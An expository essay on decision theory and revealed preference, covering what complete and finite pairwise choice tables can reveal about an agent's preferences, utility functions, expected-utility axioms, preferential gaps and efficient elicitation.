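# What choices between every pair of options would reveal about an agent's preferences, and what finite, noisy choices can

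## The experiment over all pairs and what it idealises

In decision theory and economics, a preference is a comparison. As Border (2012) points out in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, someone who prefers motorcycling must prefer it to something else. Nobody can observe this comparison directly, so both fields infer it from choices. Someone who prefers x to y will take x when offered just those two. The fullest evidence of this kind would be a record of what someone takes from every possible pair of options, and theorists often reason as if they had that record. In the imagined experiment that produces it, an elicitor offers each pair to a chooser (a person, an animal or a machine) and records the picks in a complete choice table.

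### Three options, then four

Suppose the options are an apple, a pear and a plum. They make three pairs, and the chooser must take exactly one fruit from each. Each choice has two possible outcomes, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible tables of choices.

| Apple or pear | Pear or plum | Apple or plum | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | pear | apple | apple, pear, plum |
| apple | plum | apple | apple, plum, pear |
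| apple | plum | plum | plum, apple, pear |
| pear | pear | apple | pear, apple, plum |
| pear | pear | plum | pear, plum, apple |
| pear | plum | plum | plum, pear, apple |
| apple | pear | plum | cycle |
| pear | plum | apple | cycle |

With three options x, y and z, six of the eight possible patterns of pairwise choice are rankings from best to worst. The other two are cycles. In one, the chooser takes x over y, y over z, and z over x, and in the other, all three choices are reversed.

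The elicitor wants to learn the chooser's preference relation, the set of statements "x is at least as good as y" that hold for that chooser. If x is at least as good as y but not the reverse, the chooser strictly prefers x; if both hold, the chooser is indifferent. The relation is complete if at least one direction holds for every pair. Where neither does, there is a preferential gap. Border gives the example of a holiday in Cork or in Ayr. He may have no feeling that relates the two, which he distinguishes from feeling that they are equally good. The relation is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z. A utility function assigns a number to each option and gives the higher number to the preferred one. Each of the six rankings has a utility function (3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 both work), but a cycle has none, because each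 option's number would have to be larger than itself.

A complete table of choices does not require a complete preference relation. A chooser who has no ranking of Cork and Ayr, not even as equals, still has to pick one. So does a chooser who is indifferent between them. The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* point out that we only ever see the single object a person chose, and that the person may have liked another just as much. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) suggested testing for indifference by adding a small bonus to one of the two options. If the chooser then goes for whichever option carries the bonus, the two were equally good. He admitted that this begs the question to some extent, since the tester must already know what counts as a small bonus.

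Authors also differ on whether a chooser with a cycle has preferences at all. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert 2017) requires a preference to be complete but not necessarily transitive, so a chooser with a cycle has a preference, though an unusual one. An earlier version of the paper, *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert 2017), built transitivity into the definition, so a chooser with a cycle has no preference for the elicitor to find. Savage treated transitivity as a standard for his own choices. A cycle among his preferences made him uncomfortable in much the way a contradiction among his beliefs did, and on reflection he found it easy to reverse one of the three preferences involved. Whether other choosers would do the same is an empirical question.

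Adding a fig brings the number of options to four, which gives six pairs and 64 possible tables. Of these, 24 are rankings and 40 contain a cycle. In 8 of the 40, the chooser takes one fruit over each of the others and the cycle runs among the remaining three, so there is still a clear favourite. In another 8, there is a clear least favourite and the cycle runs among the other three. In the last 24, a cycle runs through all four fruits, so there is no clear favourite or least favourite.

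With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Twenty options make 190 pairs, which allow about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ tables, of which only 2.4 × 10¹⁸ are rankings. A chooser who tosses a fair coin for each pair will produce a ranking with probability 3/4 for three options, 3/8 for four, and less than one in 10³⁸ for twenty. So finding no cycles among three fruits is hardly evidence of anything, but finding none among twenty is very strong evidence that some orderly process produced the answers.

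A menu is the set of options offered in one choice. The four fruits make eleven menus of two or more options, but the experiment uses only the six pairs. A lottery is an option that yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability, such as an even chance of an apple or a plum. Because the probability can take any value between 0 and 1, even two fruits give infinitely many lotteries, so a complete table of choices between such lotteries has infinitely many entries.

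### Four idealisations

Phrases like "unlimited data" or "a perfectly rational agent" tend to combine four assumptions that are better treated separately, because any one can fail while the other three hold.

The elicitor asks about every pair of options. At ten seconds a question, the 190 pairs from 20 options take about half an hour. A thousand options make 499,500 pairs, which would take 58 days without sleep, and a table of every pair of lotteries could never be finished because there are infinitely many. Asking about every pair also assumes that neither the chooser nor the options change in the meantime. Border imagines eating a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday, all from the same cafeteria. This could count as three observations of choice from one menu, or as one observation of choice among three-day plans. Taken to the extreme, the second reading treats a whole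 life as a single choice, which would reveal almost nothing about the person's preferences.

The experiment assumes that the chooser never picks the less preferred option and that the elicitor never records the wrong one. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers and colleagues describe an experimenter, Alice, who offers pairs of options to a subject, Bob. In their first model, Bob always chooses in line with his preference. In their second, he may make mistakes, and Alice may assume only that he picks the option he prefers more than half the time. Even the error-free model relies on the hypothesis that Bob's preferences drive his choices. *Choice, Preferences and Utility* makes the same point more generally, saying that "chose x, so prefers x" follows from a model of the chooser and is not true by definition.

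The experiment assumes that the elicitor has unlimited computing power. This hardly matters for a complete table of twenty options with no wrong answers. Any cycle in a complete table contains a cycle of three, so the elicitor can check for cycles by looking through the 1,140 triples. The assumption starts to matter when a few answers are wrong and the elicitor wants the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. Trying all 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rankings at a billion a second would take about 77 years, and although there are faster ways to search, they have limits too. The essay *Unbounded analysis* uses chess to show how large the gap can be between solving a problem with unlimited computing power and solving it on a real machine. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play perfectly by searching every legal line of play, which no real machine could do. A computer beat the world champion 47 years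 later, after several new ideas had been developed.

The experiment also assumes that the chooser can work out what each option leads to. Suppose someone can choose between £5 and a ticket that pays £100 if the ten-thousandth decimal digit of π is a 7. Most people would treat the ticket as a one-in-ten chance of £100. The rational person in Savage's theory would not, because that person follows every logical implication and so would know the digit. An ordinary chooser who takes the ticket has made no mistake, since the choice fits what they want and what they know. But the choice reveals how they rank the ticket as described, which may not match how they rank £5 against what the ticket will actually pay.

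Savage acknowledged how demanding this assumption is. Taken to its limit, "look before you leap" would have a person choose, now, one policy for the rest of their life in its smallest details. He called this "utterly ridiculous" and said that nobody can plan even a picnic or play a game of chess that way. He proposed applying the theory to small, artificially limited problems instead, though he could give no sharp rule for choosing them. *Making decisions in large worlds* also distinguishes small worlds, in which it is always feasible to look before leaping, from large ones, and argues that decisions in large worlds need something beyond the standard theory.

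### From shopping baskets to pairs

The modern idea of inferring preferences from choices comes from a 1938 paper by the economist Paul Samuelson. According to Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, economists of the 1870s understood utility as felt pleasure and pain. Their successors in the 1930s and 1940s kept only the ranking of options as better or worse, but still treated it as something in the consumer's mind. Samuelson's approach, later called revealed preference theory, aimed to avoid mental states and rely only on consistent behaviour. To be consistent, someone who chooses A when B is available should choose B only when A is unavailable.

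Samuelson's data were purchases rather than choices between pairs. His consumer has an income, faces prices, and buys one batch of goods out of all the affordable ones. A consumer who buys one batch when they could have afforded a second has selected the first over the second, and Samuelson's postulate forbids them from also selecting the second over the first. Kenneth Arrow moved away from budgets in 1959, when he proposed that the theory should cover choices from all finite sets of options. In the passage that Border quotes, Arrow credits Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen with observing that Samuelson's postulate appeals to intuition because people think about two options at a time.

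Nobody has a record of choices from all finite sets, and some economists consider that a decisive objection to assuming one. According to Border, Hal Varian's position is that a theorem requiring choices from every pair and triple is useless for testing the theory on what shoppers actually buy. Amartya Sen had argued in 1971 that an axiom about all budgets also goes beyond the data, because even with two goods there are infinitely many budgets and an economist observes only a few. Both seem to be right about different uses of the theory.

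Sen's reply shows that restricting the theory to budgets does not make it purely observational, but the reply does not give Varian a way to run his test.

Decision theory went further than Arrow. Savage, whose book first appeared in 1954, based his theory on preferences between pairs of acts. To prefer one act to another means, loosely, that one would decide on it if those two were the only acts available. He wanted decisions to settle what a person prefers, at least in principle, and objected to relying on introspection. Later work mostly skipped collecting decisions. Chambers and colleagues observe that decision theorists often discuss identification but "presume access to the agent's full preference relation." In that literature, identification usually means that the full relation determines something further, such as a utility function. Here it means, more basically, that complete data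 of a given kind are compatible with only one preference relation.

### Why study an experiment nobody can run

Border calls complete demand data an idealisation that nobody could collect, but still sees value in asking what such data would look like. One reason to ask is that the ideal case shows the most that real data could reveal. The blog post *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020) explains the reasoning for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, but the argument applies more widely. Suppose we remove a constraint from a hard problem, such as the limit on data. Any solution to the original problem also solves the relaxed one, so the relaxed problem cannot be harder. If the relaxed problem still has no solution, more data will not help with the original.

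If two different preference relations would produce the same complete choice table, an elicitor cannot tell them apart from any selection of pairs, because the selection is part of the table. Suppose one chooser strictly prefers apples to pears, while another likes them equally and takes the apple out of habit. Their answers may agree on all 190 pairs, and then they also agree on any 30 of them. Statisticians have long distinguished this kind of ignorance from the kind caused by small samples. *A general theory of identification* (2020) traces the distinction to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 described identification as the study of limits that remain "even from an infinite number of observations."

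The argument applies only to data of the same kind. Savage's bonus adds a new option, the pear plus a penny, and the enlarged table may distinguish the two choosers even though the old one could not.

It also applies more clearly to some of the idealisations than to others. Asking about every pair and computing without limit are strict relaxations, because they give the elicitor more to work with. Removing errors and giving the chooser perfect foresight change the chooser instead. An error-free chooser picks the apple every time, whether it prefers the apple slightly or greatly. If slips are more common when the options are close, repeated noisy answers can provide information about strength of preference that error-free answers don't. A limit proved for error-free choices therefore may not hold for noisy ones.

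Success in the ideal case also does not guarantee success in practice. *Preference Identification*, by Chambers and colleagues, gives a simple example. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the chooser always prefers the larger. The elicitor asks about pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1, gets correct answers, and assumes that preferences are continuous, meaning roughly that they do not jump between neighbouring options. From the answers for all such pairs, the elicitor can conclude that 1 is at least as good as 0. But after any finite number of answers, some continuous preference fits all of them and still ranks 0 strictly above 1.

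Another danger is that an idealisation can simplify away the thing one wanted to understand, as *Unbounded analysis* warns. Assuming error-free choice may do this, because separating what people want from the mistakes they make is a large part of the difficulty with real choosers. Paul Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" keeps the unlimited data but allows mistakes. The four idealisations therefore need to be removed separately, to see what the elicitor can no longer conclude about the chooser's preferences without each one.

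## Theory of complete data: what a full table of choices determines

If a complete, error-free choice table for a finite set of options contains no cycle, the options form a ranking. The elicitor can find this ranking by counting how many of the others each option beats. For four fruits without a cycle, the counts are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and these counts are a utility function. Any cycle produces a tie in the counts, so the elicitor can also use them to check for cycles.

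The result extends to preference relations that include indifference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that on a finite set, a utility function exists if and only if the relation is complete and transitive. But the utilities represent only the order of the options, so their averages are meaningless. In the encyclopedia's example, one pair of options has utilities 2 and 4, which average 3, and another has 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 changes no choice in the table, but it raises the second average to 5, above the first.

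### When there are too many options to list

A utility function still exists if the options form an endless list. The first option on the list gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and each option's utility is the total weight of everything it beats. If the chooser prefers x to y, then x beats y and everything y beats, so x has the higher utility.

Some sets are too large to list, such as all possible quantities of two goods. For these, Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that a complete, transitive and continuous preference always has a utility function. Continuity means that if a chooser prefers one bundle of goods to another, the preference survives sufficiently small changes in either bundle. The result holds because bundles with fractional quantities can be listed, and continuity ties every other bundle to nearby bundles on the list. Chambers and colleagues prove in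 *Preference Identification* that, for the same reason, infinitely many choices among a listable set of options spread densely through the whole set can identify a continuous preference everywhere.

Lexicographic preference is the standard case where this fails. A car buyer with such a preference always takes the safer car and looks at comfort only when two cars are equally safe. Safety and comfort can each take any value from 0 to 1. This buyer prefers a car with safety 0.5 and full comfort to one with safety 0.5 and no comfort, but any increase in the second car's safety reverses the choice, so the preference is not continuous.

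A preference that ranks cars by safety, and by comfort only when safety is equal, has no utility function if safety can take any value from 0 to 1. At each level of safety, the most comfortable car needs a higher number than the least comfortable one, so each level takes up an interval on the number line. These intervals can't overlap, because every car at a higher level of safety beats every car at a lower one. Each interval therefore contains a different fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of safety. This is impossible because the fractions can be put in a list, while the numbers from 0 to 1 can't.

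Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, complained that finance textbooks overlooked this and treated completeness and transitivity as sufficient for a utility function to exist, when they can fail to be sufficient even with a single good. Still, the elicitor who has the car buyer's table has all the information about the buyer's preferences. The table gives an answer for every pair and has no cycles, but it can't be reduced to one number per car.

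### Lotteries turn an order into a scale

Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that choices between gambles could measure the distances between options, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern built a theorem on the idea in 1944. Suppose a chooser ranks four fruits, from best to worst, as apple, pear, fig, plum. For every probability p, the chooser is offered either a pear for certain or a lottery that yields the apple with probability p and the plum otherwise. The chooser takes the pear whenever p is below 0.8 and the lottery whenever it is above 0.8.

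We can set the plum's utility at 0 and the apple's at 1. If the chooser values a lottery at its expected utility, meaning the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, the lottery at the switching point is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so the pear's utility is also 0.8. If the chooser switches at 0.3 when the fig replaces the pear, the fig's utility is 0.3. The chooser never has to report a tie, because the elicitor finds it from the strict choices on either side.

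The two end points were arbitrary. Starting from 10 for the plum and 60 for the apple would give 50 for the pear and 25 for the fig. Whatever the end points, the step from plum to pear is four times the step from pear to apple. On the original scale, a coin toss between a pear and a plum has an expected utility of 0.4 and a fig has a utility of 0.3, so the chooser should take the coin toss over a fig for certain. If the chooser takes the fig, expected utility doesn't fit this table.

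Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions under which such a scale exists. It covers all lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, including lotteries whose prizes are further lotteries, and has four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. The others are:

- **Continuity:** if M lies between L and N in the ranking, some lottery over L and N is exactly as good as M.
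- **Independence:** L is at least as good as M if and only if a chance p of L, with N otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of M, with N otherwise. This holds for every N and every p above zero.

A preference relation satisfies all four if and only if some utility function over the outcomes represents it by expected utility. The function is unique up to its zero point and its unit.

Independence is the axiom people most famously break. Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in the early 1950s that shows this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a hundred numbered tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a lottery in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is between a lottery in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the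 rest paying nothing in each. Many of the same people choose the lottery with the $2,500 prize. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first answer requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller. Someone who chooses this way can still have a complete table with no cycles, and therefore a ranking of lotteries, but no expected utility scale can produce that ranking.

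Even when the scale exists, it can be read in more than one way. A switching point of 0.8 might mean that the chooser likes pears nearly as much as apples, or that the chooser dislikes gambling and wants very good odds before giving up a certain pear. The table is the same in both cases. It also doesn't show whether one person wants something more than another person does. In the encyclopedia's example, two people make identical choices among holidays and holiday lotteries, but a trip to Cardiff is a dream come true for one and the best of a bad lot for the other.

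### Beliefs and utilities together

Most real options don't come with stated probabilities. Savage represents such options as acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. Going out without an umbrella, for example, yields a wet walk if it rains and a pleasant one if it doesn't. Preferences between acts can reveal beliefs. If someone would rather win a prize on heads than win the same prize on tails, they presumably think heads is more likely, and Savage defined "more likely" by this preference.

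His theorem needs six axioms. Preferences over acts must be complete and transitive. If two acts have the same outcome in some event, replacing that shared outcome with another must not change which act the chooser prefers (the sure-thing principle). The ranking of outcomes must be the same whichever event occurs, and the event the chooser would rather bet on must not depend on the prize. The chooser must also have at least one strict preference. Finally, the states must be divisible into events so unlikely that changing an act's outcome in any one of them never overturns a strict preference. If these axioms hold, preferences over acts determine one probability function for the chooser's beliefs and a utility function unique up to zero point and unit.

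In 1963 Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a simpler route by letting an act yield a lottery with known odds in each state. The elicitor can then measure beliefs as in the fruit example, by offering a choice between two options. The first gives an apple if it rains tomorrow and a plum otherwise. The second is a lottery that gives an apple with probability p and a plum otherwise. If the chooser switches between them at p = 0.4, they give rain a probability of 0.4. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) use this setting in *Recovering Utility* to ask when choices can recover the beliefs and the utility function separately.

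Both methods assume that utility does not depend on the event. Suppose a chooser thinks hot and cold weather are equally likely tomorrow, and gets utility 2 from lemonade in the heat, 1 from lemonade in the cold and 0 from nothing. A bet that gives lemonade if it is hot has expected utility 1/2 × 2 = 1. A lottery that gives lemonade with probability p, whatever the weather, has expected utility 1.5p. As p rises, the chooser switches from the bet to the lottery at p = 2/3, and the elicitor wrongly concludes that the chooser thinks the probability of heat is 2/3.

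If only lemonade is affected, other choices in the table will show the mistake. With cash as the prize, the chooser switches at 1/2, which violates the axiom that the prize makes no difference to which event someone bets on. But if every outcome matters twice as much in the heat, every prize gives a switching point of 2/3, the chooser satisfies all the axioms, and no choice between acts reveals the error. Expected utility depends only on probability multiplied by utility, so doubling the probability of one state relative to another while halving the utilities in that state leaves every choice the same. The theorem's probability function is therefore unique only among representations that keep utility the same across states. The elicitor has to assume that the chooser's own utilities are the same across states.

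An elicitor could instead describe the outcomes more finely, as "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather". But Savage's theorem requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this includes an act yielding lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. Nobody can offer such an act, and Richard Jeffrey's alternative theory avoids the problem by treating acts, outcomes and events all as propositions. In Jeffrey's theory, however, even complete preferences may fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two propositions is more likely.

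### Ties and gaps

So far we have mostly taken the preference relation as given. A table of forced choices contains less information, because each entry records only one pick. Chambers and colleagues distinguish two ways of reading a pick. On the strong reading, choosing x over y shows a strict preference for x, while on the weak reading it shows only that x is at least as good as y. Under the weak reading, someone who is indifferent between all the options could have produced any table, even one with cycles.

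Preferential gaps make it harder still to infer preferences from choices. Danan observes in *Dissertation Abstract* that if preferences are complete, the elicitor can infer them from choices between pairs, apart from the usual trouble with indifference. Without completeness this is no longer possible, because an agent may choose between options it cannot rank. Border's holidaymaker, for example, cannot rank Cork against Ayr but still goes to one of them.

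The usual way to tell a gap from a tie is the small-improvement test, which starts from Savage's idea of adding a bonus. Suppose the chooser prefers the Cork holiday with £20 of spending money ("sweetened Cork") to plain Cork. If Cork and Ayr were equally good, the chooser must also prefer sweetened Cork to Ayr. If the chooser still has no preference between sweetened Cork and Ayr, then Cork and Ayr were not equally good, and since neither was better, there is a gap.

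However, the test relies on knowing that the chooser has no preference, which a forced choice doesn't record. Suppose this person chooses Ayr in every doubtful case and goes to Cork only once the bonus reaches £300. Someone who has no gap and thinks Ayr is worth £300 more gives the same answers. A less consistent person might choose Cork over Ayr, then Ayr over sweetened Cork. Since they also choose sweetened Cork over plain Cork, their choices form a cycle. The cycle rules out preferences that are both complete and transitive, but it could come from either a gap or cyclic strict preferences.

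Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness*, get further by using a richer record, which lists everything the chooser would be willing to take from each menu. The undecided holidaymaker would take either option when choosing between Cork and Ayr, or between sweetened Cork and Ayr. From all three, they would take sweetened Cork or Ayr, but never plain Cork. The standard consistency condition in economics, the weak axiom of revealed preference, forbids this, because plain Cork and Ayr were both acceptable as a pair, but only Ayr is acceptable once sweetened Cork is added. Eliaz and Ok replace it with a weaker condition. A chooser may reject an option from a menu only if they would take some other option from that menu and never take the rejected one from any menu containing that other option. The holidaymaker can therefore reject plain Cork, because they would take sweetened Cork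 and never take plain Cork when sweetened Cork is available.

In their theory, two options are equally good if they compare the same way with every other option. There is a gap between them if some third option compares differently with each, as sweetened Cork does here by beating Cork but not Ayr. If no third option does this, choices cannot reveal a gap, because a tie would produce the same choices. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) applied a similar idea in the laboratory by letting subjects select several options from one menu.

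Gaps can also have different causes. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) separates indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes. Someone unable to choose between two seaside holidays may be unsure how likely rain is, or may know the odds but be unsure how much a wet beach matters. On one view, however, a preference is just a disposition to choose, so anyone who always picks something has complete preferences by definition.

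### From pairs to larger menus

A table of pairs doesn't by itself determine what someone takes from a menu of three. Amartya Sen worked out the extra conditions needed, in a paper of 1971. Say that an option is acceptable in a menu if the chooser would be willing to take it from that menu. Three of his conditions matter here:

- **Property α:** an option that is acceptable in a menu is also acceptable in any smaller menu that contains it.
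- **Property γ:** an option that is acceptable in each of several menus is also acceptable in the menu that combines them.
- **Property β:** if two options are both acceptable in a menu, then in any larger menu either both are acceptable or neither is.

If choices satisfy α and γ, the choices from pairs determine the choices from every menu. An option is acceptable in a menu exactly when it is acceptable against each of the other options there. For example, if an apple is acceptable against each of the other fruits in a bowl, γ implies that it is acceptable in the whole bowl, and α implies the converse. If choices satisfy α and β, the preference relation behind them is also complete and transitive. The undecided holidaymaker's choices satisfy α and γ but violate β, so a failure of β can be a sign of a gap in preferences.

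If the chooser has exactly one acceptable option in each menu, α is enough. It also rules out cycles. Someone who takes an apple over a pear, a pear over a plum and a plum over an apple cannot choose from all three without breaking α, because they turned down each fruit in one of the pairs.

Sen later questioned whether a sensible person must satisfy α. A distant acquaintance invites you to tea, and you would rather go than not. Then he offers you a choice of tea, cocaine or not coming at all, and you stay away. You took tea over staying away from the menu of two, and the reverse from the menu of three. Nothing odd has happened to your preferences, since the larger menu told you something about your host. (Experimenters have found other menu effects that are harder to excuse.)

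### What counts as the same option

A natural defence of the reluctant guest is that tea with a man who offers cocaine is not the same option as tea with a man who offers only tea. The philosopher John Broome showed how far this defence can go. His character Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. These preferences form a cycle unless staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains are different options, in which case there are four options and no cycle.

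The same move removes any cycle. If each option's description includes the option the chooser turned down, the three fruits become six options, such as "an apple instead of a pear" and "an apple instead of a plum", and each appears in only one of the three pairs. A cycle needs options that appear in more than one pair, so no answers could form one. Twenty fruits become 380 options in 190 separate pairs. Any table of choices is then consistent with transitivity. No elicitor can offer the choices that could test it, such as "an apple instead of a pear" against "a plum instead of an apple".

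Redescribing the outcomes can also reconcile independence with the choices that seem to break it in Allais's problem. Winning nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may come with regret, which would make it worse than simply winning nothing. To keep redescription from making every choice consistent with the theory, Broome counts two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice's cycle then violates transitivity if it is irrational to care about the difference between the two ways of staying at home. This makes transitivity a real constraint again, but the elicitor needs a view about which preferences are reasonable, and that can't come from the table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others accept that the theory excludes nothing and use it to organise a person's desires and beliefs rather than to judge them.

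### Choices and the chooser's beliefs

Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. An elicitor who records "wasabi over nothing" in the table will make bad predictions about what Sam eats next. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) uses this example, from Johanna Thoma, to explain why many philosophers reject the view that preferences are just patterns in choice. If that view were right, choices alone would be enough to work out Sam's preferences, but we also need to know what Sam believed.

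Daniel Hausman has defended this argument most persistently. In *Revealed-Preference Theory*, Hausman (2011) argues that economists work with preferences that are "subjective states that determine choices only in conjunction with beliefs," so economists who hold that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous misdescribe what economists do. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) finds the clearest illustration in game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. To explain what they do, a theorist needs their preferences over the four possible results, but neither player can choose a result. Each picks only an action, based on what they expect the other to do.

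The revealed preference theorist can respond by putting beliefs into the description of the options, while still treating preferences themselves as patterns in choice. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, calls this a "limited mentalism". In Beck's summary, she holds that the description should fit what the chooser believes about the options and their consequences, as long as those beliefs are consistent, and that it should include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would affect some choice. Sam's entry becomes "what Sam takes to be avocado over nothing". Someone who usually drinks coffee but has tea before an important meeting gets separate entries for days with and without such meetings.

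Beck objects that the second condition implicitly reintroduces motives. A feature changes what someone chooses because they care about it, so finding the relevant features means finding out what their preferences respond to. This seems right, but the objection is weaker than Beck suggests. An elicitor can discover that meetings matter by telling the chooser about a meeting on some days and not on others, and watching what they drink. The elicitor needs some knowledge of what the chooser believes, but no theory of why meetings make them want tea. Thoma (2023), in *Reply to Hausman*, defends first describing the options in whatever detail captures the pattern of choices, and then asking which mental states explain it.

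The two sides give much the same advice to someone filling in a choice table, which is to label the options as the chooser understands them. Savage's theorem still requires this, even though it derives beliefs from choices. It yields the chooser's probabilities for states of the world, but it assumes that the elicitor knows which outcome the chooser expects from each act in each state. If the elicitor has written "wasabi" where Sam expects avocado, the theorem will assign avocado's utility to wasabi.

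## Theory of finite, error-free choices: how much must be asked

A complete choice table for twenty options has 190 entries, but if we already know that the agent's preferences are strict and transitive, we can infer most of the entries without asking. For example, an agent that chooses an apple over a pear and a pear over a plum would also choose the apple over the plum.

This saving has a limit. Twenty options have about 2.43 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings, and each question has only two possible answers. With 61 questions there are 2⁶¹ possible sets of answers, or about 2.31 × 10¹⁸, which is slightly too few to tell all the rankings apart. So the elicitor may need at least 62 questions.

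A simple method comes close to this. The elicitor ranks two options, then inserts the others one at a time, comparing each new option with the middle of the ranking so far, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. The twentieth option has 20 possible places, so five questions are enough to place it. Ranking all 20 options takes at most 69 questions, and a less obvious method that Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959 takes at most 62. For a thousand options, the simple method needs at most 8,977 questions, while asking about every pair takes 499,500. At ten seconds per question, that is about 25 hours instead of 58 days.

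Finding only the favourite of twenty options takes 19 questions. The elicitor keeps the winner of each comparison and compares it with the next option. No method can use fewer questions, because every option except the favourite has to lose at least once.

The elicitor can rank everything in 62 or 69 questions only by choosing each question based on the earlier answers. An elicitor who must write the whole list in advance needs all 190 pairs. This is because two rankings can differ only in the order of their bottom two options. Both then lead to the same choice from any menu that contains a third option, so only a question about the pair itself can tell them apart. Any two options might turn out to be the bottom two, so the list must include every pair, even if larger menus are allowed.

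This is a special case of a result in Healy and Leo (2025), *Which Experiments Test a Model?* In their setting, an experimenter wants to know which of several groups a chooser's ranking belongs to, where the groups together cover every ranking. A fixed list of menus is enough if and only if it separates every pair of rankings that belong to different groups and differ by one swap of neighbouring options.

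### The price of skipping questions

The insertion method cannot detect cycles, because it only compares options whose order is still open, and either answer will fit some ranking. Even if a chooser tossed a coin for each pair, the method would produce a ranking of twenty options, although the complete table of their choices would almost certainly contain cycles. The method assumes transitivity, so the ranking it produces is not evidence that the choices are transitive.

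Making sure that there is no cycle takes nearly the full table. Suppose the elicitor skips two pairs that share an option, say apple–pear and pear–plum. If the chooser takes the apple over the plum, they could still take the plum over the pear and the pear over the apple, which would complete a cycle. If they take the plum over the apple, the opposite answers would complete one. No two skipped pairs can therefore share an option, so with twenty options the elicitor can skip at most ten of the 190 pairs. Being certain that there is no cycle takes at least 180 answers, while finding the ranking, if a ranking exists, takes only 62.

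Other assumptions can reduce the number of questions even further. Healy and Leo generated a random example with nine objects and three types of chooser, each type consisting of three rankings. If only these nine rankings are possible, one choice from a menu of three objects reveals the chooser's type, because each type has a different favourite among the three. If the experimenter also wants to check that the chooser has one of the nine rankings, the smallest sufficient list has 24 menus, compared with 36 for asking about every pair. Even these 24 menus can't check for cycles in general, because Healy and Leo assume that the chooser has a transitive ranking.

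### Asking for less than a ranking

Many elicitors don't need the whole ranking. Healy and Leo take an example from a 1951 experiment in which people ranked plates of eggs and bacon. Suppose the plates are two eggs with two rashers, three eggs with one, and one egg with three. Economists often assume that people don't rank a balanced mixture below both extremes. To test this with choices between pairs, the experimenter must offer the balanced plate against each of the other two. A single choice from all three isn't enough, because someone's favourite doesn't reveal which plate they like least. But one question is enough if people can pick their two favourites from the three.

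They also used data on how 42 people ranked seven breakfast items. A standard clustering method divided the rankings into two groups, and three of the 21 possible pairs were enough to tell the groups apart: coffee cake or buttered toast, jelly donut or blueberry muffin, and toast pop-up or jelly donut. These three questions only work for people whose ranking is already in the data. Someone with a different ranking would usually still be assigned to a group, but the assignment might not mean much.

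An elicitor might also want to avoid learning more than necessary, for example to protect people's privacy. *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments* (Kumar, 2026) works out exactly when this is possible. One application is a survey that should reveal which products a person prefers to buying nothing, but not how the person ranks those products.

This is impossible for most shortlists, including "your best two". Suppose there are three acceptable products, A, B and C. People who rank them A, B, C and people who rank them B, A, C have the same best two, so the survey must not distinguish between them. But any menu that contains both A and B does distinguish between them, because the first group takes A and the second takes B. The same reasoning rules out every menu with two or more products. The only menus left offer a choice between one product and nothing, and these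 reveal which products are acceptable but not which two are best.

Kumar proves that only two kinds of shortlist avoid the problem, if the rule treats all products alike, never skips a better product for a worse one, and always selects something when anything is acceptable. One contains only the favourite acceptable product, and finding it takes one menu of every product plus the option of buying nothing. The other contains all the acceptable products, and finding them takes one choice per product, between that product and buying nothing.

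The result also limits what people can be paid to report truthfully. According to *Constrained preference elicitation* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2021), when people have their own beliefs about the outcome of a prize draw, an elicitor can get truthful reports of a person's type if and only if choices from some list of menus define the types. If people accept stated odds for the draw, the elicitor can get truthful reports of more types.

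### Measuring a utility by halving

An elicitor could ask about infinitely many lotteries, but the expected utility axioms make most of these questions unnecessary. In the earlier example, the chooser's switching point put the pear's utility at 0.8, on a scale from 0 for the plum to 1 for the apple. An elicitor who doesn't know this can first offer a choice between the pear and a lottery with an even chance of an apple or a plum. The chooser takes the pear, so its utility is at least 1/2. They take the pear again when the chance of an apple is 3/4, but they take the lottery when it is 7/8, so the pear's utility is between 3/4 and 7/8.

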